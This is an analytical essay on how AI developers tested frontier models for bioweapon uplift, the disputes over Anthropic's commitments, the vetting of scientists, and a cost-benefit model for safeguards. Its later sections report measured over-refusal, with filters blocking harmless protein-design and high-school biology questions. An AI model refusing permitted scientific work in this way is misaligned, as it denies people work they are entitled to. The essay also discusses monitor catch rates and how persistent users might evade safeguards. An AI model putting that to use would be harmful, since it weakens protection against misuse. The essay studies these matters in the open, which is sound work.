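Three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Anson Ho and Arden Berg reviewed for Epoch AI the biology tests that eight developers had published, to see whether the tests could show that a model would help an amateur build a weapon.

Ho and Berg began with benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had overtaken human experts on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was the most informative, because it covers practical problems in virology. They gave less weight to ProtocolQA, since its planted errors may not resemble real mistakes and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They also thought Anthropic was wrong to call the VCT saturated. The best score at the time was 43.8%, so the test could still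 separate stronger models from weaker ones.

These benchmarks were of little use for ruling out risk once models scored highly on them. Anthropic's planning trial and similar tests might have been more informative, but the developers published too little about them for outsiders to interpret the results. None of the tests did much to measure hands-on laboratory skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two physical barriers that sceptics stress.

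Ho and Berg doubted that those barriers were reason enough to dismiss the risk. Expert virologists did not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, some know-how can be learned from text, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but that they left the danger plausible, so Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

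That last step relies on the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy at the time. Someone who thinks a company should restrict a model only after finding a danger could accept everything else in the review and still reject its conclusion.

The argument also applies beyond Opus 4. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, and they pointed out that nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. They didn't go on to say that OpenAI's models of that spring needed stricter safeguards too, but that seems to follow if being unable to rule out the danger justified them for Opus 4.

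### Praise for OpenAI, and doubts about its safeguards

OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent in July, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed it. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran presented the High classification as a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence. Teran also approved of OpenAI's decision to design its monitoring to detect patterns of misuse over the weeks or months an attacker would need.

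Teran took OpenAI's test results as given, so the article offers a policy judgment but no new evidence about the model. Teran also left several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist determined users and how quickly OpenAI would detect them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised OpenAI for never explaining why o3 was below High, agreed that the agent might be dangerous in biology. This made the safeguards far more important, because OpenAI was now relying on them to keep the product safe. He judged them moderately robust. The model's training prevented harmful answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and the monitor caught 84% of a third set.

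If the two layers failed independently, about 0.5% to 2% of dangerous requests would get past both. An attacker who needed a hundred answers would get very few and would set off the monitor dozens of times. But the layers may not fail independently, since wording that gets past one could also get past the other. Stein-Perlman doubted that the safeguards would stop persistent users, and expected people whom OpenAI banned to come back with new accounts. If they did, the long timeline that reassured Teran would offer less protection, because monitoring one account at a time would cover only part of the project.

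Outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, attacked the safeguards before release and found weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. Stein-Perlman thought this left it unclear how hard it would be to find more.

Some reviewers still support acting early. After scientists produced new viruses with AI, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building several layers of defence before AI's ability to enable bioweapons becomes undeniable. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, the Stanford team behind one such virus used a different kind of AI from the chatbots that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting. The result therefore supports preparing early for AI in biology generally, but it is not evidence about what a novice could do with Claude or ChatGPT.

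### Unexplained thresholds and missing trials

Epoch AI complained mainly that outsiders had to take most of the results on trust. Anthropic had not published the rubric for its planning trial or explained where its uplift thresholds came from, and one of those thresholds seemed to require a score above 100%. Yet Anthropic had disclosed more than any other developer. It reported ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear threshold for any individual test. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any biology evaluations.

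The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap when it compared seven developers in mid-2025. It listed a human uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't, for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently counted only recent models, because OpenAI had run a trial with GPT-4 and Meta had run one with Llama 3. It also gave credit for any trial, however small. Still, the comparison shows that developers rarely ran such trials on their latest models.

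Some critics thought the thresholds were too lenient as well as unexplained. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that companies were starting to set them so high that a real virologist, who has enough skill to cause serious harm, could score below them. This objection is fair when the threshold is the performance of top experts. It is weaker against thresholds like the VCT's, which Anthropic set at the average expert score and which its models had already passed.

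Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a rubric listing the steps a successful plan must get right would help an attacker. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was valid but doubted that it explained all the omissions, since developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores and how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance.

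*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse biology requests, including 15 that any well-designed model should refuse. The paper withholds the wording of those 15 to protect dangerous material, but it publishes the selection criteria, each model's results and a digital fingerprint of every prompt, so that anyone given the text through approved channels can check that it is unaltered. Developers could publish similar information about a confidential rubric.

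Ho and Berg also worried about incentives, because a developer that finds a danger in its own model creates extra work for itself. They suggested that readers might put more trust in government institutes and independent groups such as SecureBio and RAND. But by June 2025, the published evaluations from the British and American government institutes covered only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a set of unnamed models from 2024, so the public had no government assessment of Opus 4 to compare with Anthropic's.

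More than a year later, American developers still consulted federal officials about such risks voluntarily, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. An outside review would also answer Williams and Freund's concern that Anthropic judges its own work.

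### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Other critics accused Anthropic of loosening its commitments shortly before they would apply. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete that the company had committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. He added that the policy in force in May 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 did not need it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

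Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, said the charge was false. He pointed out that the policy did specify the higher thresholds, including CBRN-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. After Anthropic made a similar point to Obsolete, Lovely updated the article but maintained that the original promise had been more demanding. In 2023 Anthropic had also said it would define "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

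Hubinger was right about the threshold, and the system card for Opus 4 describes the tests. But Anthropic had not yet worked out what safeguards ASL-4 would require. This made little difference for Opus 4, which did not seem close to CBRN-4. It mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was less sure that model was far from CBRN-4.

Lovely asked more broadly what a commitment is worth if the company can rewrite it. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not do so whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose each change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes casual changes less likely, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company's governance a veto. Lovely also gave Anthropic credit for putting substantial safeguards in place while it was still unsure it needed them.

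The other disputed change, made eight days before the release, narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and reasoned that stolen weights account for little of the danger from amateurs. That is plausible if amateurs have to steal the weights themselves. But someone else might steal a valuable model for other reasons and pass it on, and amateurs could then use it without any classifiers.

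How minor the revision was depends on how many people it exempts. Anthropic counts someone as a sophisticated insider if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights, but it has not said how many employees that covers. A later post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the exemption cannot reasonably extend to staff at the cloud companies Anthropic works with, such as Amazon and Google, which would mean Anthropic's security still has to hold up against them.

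### Sceptics who doubt that information is the obstacle

Some people doubt that an amateur with a good chatbot is much more dangerous than one without. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times under supervision.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak and their co-authors, answered the apprenticeship argument in October 2026. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argued that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This claim and the apprenticeship argument could both be true, since the first is about the easiest route and the second is about laboratory work in general. Active Site's trial partly supports both sides, because its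 novices did fairly well at cell culture but rarely finished the whole sequence.

Another sceptical argument is about motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, but the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a bioweapon.

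This record is reassuring about biologists, but less so about a technology that could give the same abilities to far more people. If American universities had awarded 10,000 of these doctorates every year since 2001, the graduates would have accumulated about 3 million person-years with that training without a deadlier attack. Statistically, that is consistent with any rate from zero to about one attack per million people per year. If ten million more people gained the same abilities and were no more inclined to misuse them, the record would be consistent with anything from no attacks to about ten a year. But the newcomers might be more inclined to misuse them than trained biologists, who have spent years on a career that an attack would end.

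Expert opinion on the risk is still divided. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough. The same month, Bettelheim and Owens reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The question combined the present with the near future, so the result doesn't show how many thought AI was already increasing the risk.

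Developers' decisions have become evidence in the debate over biological risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts the December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, which found no immediate risk, with the assessments OpenAI and Anthropic published within the next six months, which expressed more concern. It presents the 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4 as enough to trigger ASL-3. But that figure was below Anthropic's acceptable limit, and the company activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger. Treating this precaution as a finding of danger overstates how much the evidence changed.

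### Scientists whose questions the filters blocked

In May 2025, Anthropic expected its filters to catch a legitimate question only occasionally. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* similarly says that the filters for that later model should not block general scientific discussion or educational content. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that ASL-3 had proved feasible and that the company's classifiers had become increasingly accurate.

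SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reported that the filter on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, had flagged routine work in computational structural biology. Such complaints can't show how common the problem is, because users whose questions go through have no reason to complain.

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues measured whether AI models' refusals of protein-design requests depend on the target protein. They wrote 47 tasks and paired each with three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Each task was the same for all three targets, so any difference in refusals should come from the target. They put each request to 19 models five times.

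| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, most dangerous target | Refused, 15 clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

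Opus 4.7 refused more than three quarters of the harmless requests, over twice the rate of Opus 4.5. Four Claude models together refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure, but 84% of those to design an enzyme. The stated reason for nearly all of the refusals was safety policy, which suggests that a filter was blocking whole categories of request without assessing each one.

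Weidener and colleagues concluded that the stricter filter on Opus 4.7 had not improved detection of harmful requests. The benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement, because Opus 4.5 already refused every request in the two most dangerous groups. It also didn't test attempts to disguise a request or get around the safeguards, which a broader filter might catch more often. The researchers work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that applies AI to science, so they have an interest in models that answer. Protein design is also closer to what worries developers than most biology, so refusal rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

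The results for Gemini and Grok are harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to dismiss. Both models refused nearly all clearly harmful requests and under 4% of the harmless ones. At least when people ask openly, a model can refuse the worst requests without blocking most harmless protein design.

Claude Fable 5 launched with an even broader filter. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, found that the filter blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 78%, which would still be too high for the model to be useful in teaching the subject.

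Anthropic didn't dispute that it was blocking too much. Silicon Canals quoted its statement at launch that it had been necessary to be "overly conservative". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at first. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

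Anthropic also argued that dangerous and beneficial work are often hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher similarly told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon. This overlap is a good reason to be careful with virology and molecular design, but not a reason for a filter to block questions about natural selection. Anthropic treated those blocks as errors to fix.

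In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%, a large improvement for students, patients and doctors. But the company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it kept passing questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

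Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick ran into the same problem with another model in September. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), they describe asking Claude Opus 5.5 to research how a known method removes human DNA from clinical samples. The model refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 and four models with freely downloadable weights all answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, gave Opus 5 75% and the best open models 85%, and one of those open-model answers cost five cents.

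This was one question with one grader, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at biology. But it shows that a scientist or an attacker who is refused by one model can sometimes get an equally good answer from another. DeepSeek V3.2 refused only once in 75 attempts at the clearly harmful requests in RefusalBench. A strict filter on one company's model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the model is better at dangerous tasks than the alternatives. Anthropic believes Fable 5 is better at them, and has written that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

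The harm to legitimate research also weakens an argument that helped justify the 2025 decisions, that a needless safeguard does little harm. That was reasonable for a filter that rarely affected such research. But a filter that stops a model from helping professional biologists could delay treatments and vaccines, so a developer needs either stronger evidence of danger to justify it or a way to give scientists access.

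### Exemptions for vetted scientists

Both companies give some scientists fuller access to their models' biology capabilities. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for fuller answers from its main models by describing themselves and their planned work. OpenAI also offers a specialised life-science model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on controlling who can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* tells researchers that they can apply for advanced capabilities through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program.

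These programmes are a sensible answer to the complaint that filters block research, because a vetting team can consider who is asking, while a filter checks only the question. They work less well for students, independent researchers and small laboratories without the backing of a recognised institution. OpenAI's programme is for organisations, so a scientist can't apply as an individual.

Vetting also has to keep out people with real credentials and bad intentions. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the five cases it had blocked, which Bettelheim and Owens quote, linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic concluded that it would need to verify users through their accounts and institutions and keep enough data to detect misuse. An affiliation alone would not be enough, since a state programme can give its scientists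 one. Teran had asked in 2025 how OpenAI would vet researchers without letting the wrong people in. Neither company has published how many applicants it accepts or how often it later withdraws access.

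## The decision rule the cases share, and where they differ

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treated a needless safeguard as a less serious mistake than a missing one, though none of them published that comparison in numbers. Writing the comparison out shows how much each decision depended on the evidence and how much on the assumed harm from each mistake. It also helps explain why the safeguards have stayed on.

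| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, compared with the resources of 2023 | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help to an attacker with few resources, compared with using no generative AI |
| Who had to prove what | Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, or act as if it had crossed | No default for unclear cases; after a High finding, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were sufficient | No general rule for unclear cases until November 2025 |
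| Benchmarks | Mixed, with several scores too high to rule the threshold out | Mostly level with o3, which OpenAI had kept below High | Better than earlier Gemini models on every published set |
| Human trial | Small written trial, with a result just inside the acceptable limit | No large effect on novices, but with the safeguards on | None; fifteen experts gave estimates |
| Stated reason | Anthropic could not rule the threshold out | Several small gains might together have crossed the threshold | The model had reached the alert threshold, and the critical level needed more study |
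| Reversible? | Yes, but Anthropic has not reversed it | Yes, but OpenAI extended it to later models | Google reversed the finding in November but kept protections on later models |

In all three cases, the developer treated tests that failed to rule out the danger as enough reason for safeguards, even when trial evidence was weak, null or missing.

The developers did not apply this rule to every model. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 although both of its virology scores fell in the range that called for more evaluation. OpenAI kept o3 below High while warning that its models were close to that threshold. A rule that also covers these cases has to account for how likely the danger is and how burdensome the safeguards would be at the time.

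### The rule as a calculation

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. If the model has crossed and the developer omits the safeguards, the expected loss is L. If the model has not crossed and the developer adds them anyway, the loss is C. Omitting the safeguards then costs *p*L on average, and adding them costs (1 − *p*)C. Adding them is the better choice when

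*p* / (1 − *p*) > C / L.

The left side is the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. L is already an average over models above the threshold, most of which would never contribute to an attack. L counts only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, minus the cost of running them, so safeguards that stop half of the attackers are worth roughly half as much as safeguards that stop all of them.

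The two losses also differ in whether they can be reversed, since a company can switch off a classifier but can't undo an epidemic. OpenAI built this difference into its framework, which tracks only capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. When it tuned its monitors, the company also accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous responses. On a deliberately difficult test set for ChatGPT agent, about 35% of what OpenAI's second-stage monitor flagged was acceptable content.

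As an invented example, suppose L is 100 times C and *p* is 20%. The odds are then 1 to 4, above the break-even odds of 1 to 100, so the developer should add the safeguards. The average loss would be 20C without them and 0.8C with them.

New evidence would justify going without the safeguards only if it cut the odds that the model has crossed the threshold from 1 in 4 to 1 in 100, a factor of 25. A null trial does this only if a null result is 25 times as likely when the model has not crossed the threshold as when it has.

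Active Site's null result was about 2.4 times as likely if models had no effect as if they doubled the odds of success, and about 6 times as likely as if they tripled them. If crossing the threshold meant doubling those odds, the result would lower *p* from 20% to about 9%. If it meant tripling them, *p* would fall to 4%. Both figures are still well above the break-even probability of about 1%. (No developer has defined its threshold this way, so the comparison is only a rough guide.)

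While a benchmark is still hard enough, a low score can multiply the odds that a model is harmless by 25. Suppose that only 2% of dangerous models would score below some mark, but half of harmless ones would. A harmless model is then 25 times as likely as a dangerous one to score that low. Once nearly every new model scores above the mark, the developer loses its easiest evidence for not adding safeguards. A high score needn't raise *p* to justify them, because a developer that started at 20% was already far above the break-even point.

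### Where the conclusion flips

The table shows how many times more likely a null result must be if the threshold has not been crossed than if it has, for standing down to be right. This factor is the starting odds multiplied by L/C, so doubling either one doubles it.

| Starting probability | L is 10 times C | L is 100 times C | L is 1,000 times C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguards needed | About 1 | 10 |
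| 5% | No safeguards needed | 5.3 | 53 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two people can agree completely about what Active Site's trial showed and still disagree about the safeguards, because they may differ on the starting probability, the ratio or the threshold. With a starting probability of 5% and a ratio of 100, the result would be just enough to justify standing down if the threshold were a tripling of the odds, but not if it were a doubling. The same is true at 20% with a ratio of 10. Someone who starts at 1% with a ratio of 100 is almost indifferent before seeing any trial.

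Suppose that a model above the threshold, released without safeguards, would add a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, or $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If needless safeguards cost $10 million a year, the ratio is 100. If they also delay medical research worth $90 million a year, the ratio drops to 10. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the broad filters of 2026 need better evidence than the narrow ones of 2025 did.

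Developers have published very little about either the probability *p* or the ratio of losses. Anthropic later linked its decision on Opus 4 to the potential consequences of being wrong, but did not give a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers and policymakers need methods for assessing what access to a model changes. A good method of this kind could supply *p*. Setting the ratio would still require a judgement about how much blocked research to accept to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe.

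### Whether any result could lift the safeguards

If no evidence could reverse a rule's decision, the rule barely responds to evidence. With the example's inputs of 20% and 100, a trial could reverse the decision in principle, but it would have to be much better than trials usually are.

At the conventional 80% power, a null result is 4.75 times more likely without the effect than with it (95% against 20%), far short of 25. To reach 25, a single trial would need about 96% power. At the success rates in Active Site's laboratory, a trial designed to detect a doubling of the odds would need more than 600 people in each group, about eight times the actual number. Researchers could instead run several trials. Two independent null results at 80% power would give a combined factor of about 23, and three more than 100.

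More participants can't fix a flawed design, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a trial would find nothing even with a dangerous model, perhaps because the participants used it badly or because the tasks left out the step where it helps most. A null result is then at most 10 times as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one, however many people take part. For that ratio to reach 25, the chance of such a flaw has to be below 4%. Repeating the trial doesn't help if every repeat has the same flaw.

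That standard is hard to meet, and even a trial that met it would rule out the risk only for the models it tested, not for the stronger ones that followed.

So if the example's inputs are roughly right, laboratory trials alone are unlikely to lead developers to lift the safeguards. In that case the safeguards may still be justified, but they have become a standing policy for all leading models. A developer should defend them on the grounds that they impose little burden, rather than present each activation as a response to that model's test results. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by extending High to everyday models, and Anthropic by no longer trying hard to settle the question about novices.

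The procedures for reversal were also vague. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it wrote that it might remove the protections if it concluded that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy in force was stricter, allowing a model to stay at ASL-2 only if it was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic also promised to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but that review was meant to check that they were still suitable and properly implemented. The policy set no date for deciding whether Opus 4 needed them.

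Google's reversal on Deep Think is a poor example of evidence changing a decision, because it had redefined the critical level in the meantime and Google DeepMind still kept the protections on its next major model.

Developers could also relax safeguards because of what competitors do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

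In the calculation, these clauses reduce L, because a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can use another company's model. The reasoning is sound, but it has the uncomfortable result that one careless competitor could do more to get the safeguards lifted than several well-run trials.

### Whether developers gain from running trials

A trial is useful for this decision only if its result could change what the developer does. In the example, even a perfect trial would save 0.8C on average, because there is an 80% chance that the safeguards are unnecessary. A trial with 99% power would save about 0.56C, after allowing for the rare cases where it would wrongly clear a dangerous model. A trial with 80% power would save nothing, because the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the result.

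This gives developers little reason to pay for a medium-sized trial, the kind they can most easily run. Epoch AI's reviewers pointed out that a worrying result may also create more work for the company.

Anthropic's testing after May 2025 fits this pattern. With ASL-3 safeguards already in place, the biology section of the *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and added only automated tests for ASL-3. The human trial in a later Anthropic system card was an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". Anthropic was focusing on tests whose results could still affect its safeguards, which is a sensible use of a testing budget but leaves the question about novices unanswered.

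Developers still have some incentive to run wet-lab trials. Staff from all three companies helped with Active Site's trial, and Google DeepMind wrote in November 2025 that it was investing in such trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for a leading AI developer. Even if a trial never justified removing the filters altogether, it could show which steps a model helps with, so that a developer could aim its filters at those steps and leave other questions alone.

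Trials also become more useful as safeguards become more burdensome. If L is only 10 times C, the factor required at a starting probability of 20% falls from 25 to 2.5, and an ordinary trial could change the decision. A company whose filters keep its best model away from professional biologists therefore has more reason to want a good trial than Anthropic had in May 2025.

### When the precaution is a pause

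The ASL-3 safeguards required resources that a large company could spare. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only "moderate compute overhead", and estimated in its policy that the security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees. Google needed even fewer resources for its security precaution because it already met the level recommended in its framework.

The next step up could be far more disruptive. For OpenAI, a finding of Critical in biology means halting development. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not implement ASL-3 or an equally strong interim measure, it would have to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also have to pause training any comparable model until the security standard was in place.

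Suppose that at a higher threshold, L is ten times as large as before and C is a thousand times as large. The ratio of L to C falls from 100 to 1, so the developer should act only if it is more likely than not that the model has crossed the threshold. If C rises only tenfold, the ratio stays at 100, and being unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold is still enough reason to act.

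The companies' behaviour at the higher thresholds is consistent with a rule that takes costs into account. OpenAI accepted low scores on preliminary tests as ruling out Critical capability in biology. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below CBRN-4 despite "a substantial degree of uncertainty". But version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied the same burden of proof whatever the safeguards cost. Anthropic had also not specified the CBRN-4 safeguards, so nobody could estimate their cost, C. Version 3.0 dealt with this partly by giving Anthropic more room to weigh costs.

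Letting a developer do that weighing alone is risky because the company bears most of C, through lost sales and a smaller lead over its rivals, while strangers would suffer most of L. If a company bears all of C but only 1% of L, it treats a true L-to-C ratio of 100 as a ratio of 1. It would then wait until the danger was more likely than not, while the public would want it to act at a probability of 1%. A fixed commitment protects against this, even if it sometimes forces an unnecessary precaution. An outside assessor could do the same with fewer unnecessary pauses, provided the company couldn't overrule the assessment.

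A pause may harm the public as well as the company. If Karnofsky is right that less careful companies would take the lead, a pause could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The decision should account for that harm, but it is hard to estimate, and a company that wants to keep going has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

Developers can also choose something between normal release and a pause. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed switching to a less capable model in a particular domain as an interim measure, and it did much the same with biology questions to Fable 5 a year later. Such a switch makes C far smaller than a full pause would, so a developer can justify it at much lower odds. But it does little against someone who steals the weights, and stronger security is the part of the higher standards that takes longest to build.

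### Numbers, judgement and an early warning

The three companies set their criteria differently, which affects how easily outsiders can check their decisions. Anthropic published numerical limits for most of its tests on Opus 4, so readers can see that it acted even though its planning trial result was within the acceptable limit. But the limits don't include a probability, so "sufficiently far below" the threshold could mean a 0.5% or a 10% chance of having crossed it, and those lead to different decisions in the example.

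OpenAI relied on an overall judgement. This let it take account of ChatGPT agent's better literature searching, which its standard tests barely measured. It also protected the decision from a badly chosen threshold on a single test. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reached different decisions on o3 and ChatGPT agent because its estimate of *p* had risen or because C had fallen.

Google's alert threshold is a good way to keep C low, because a developer with time to prepare doesn't have to delay a release. Google lost much of this advantage with Deep Think, when the alert came late. Google DeepMind's November 2025 rule for unresolved cases is clearer than anything in OpenAI's framework.

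An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels that Google added in 2026 but objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement and had limited external accountability. The same objection applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, though Anthropic's published limits gave outsiders something specific to dispute.
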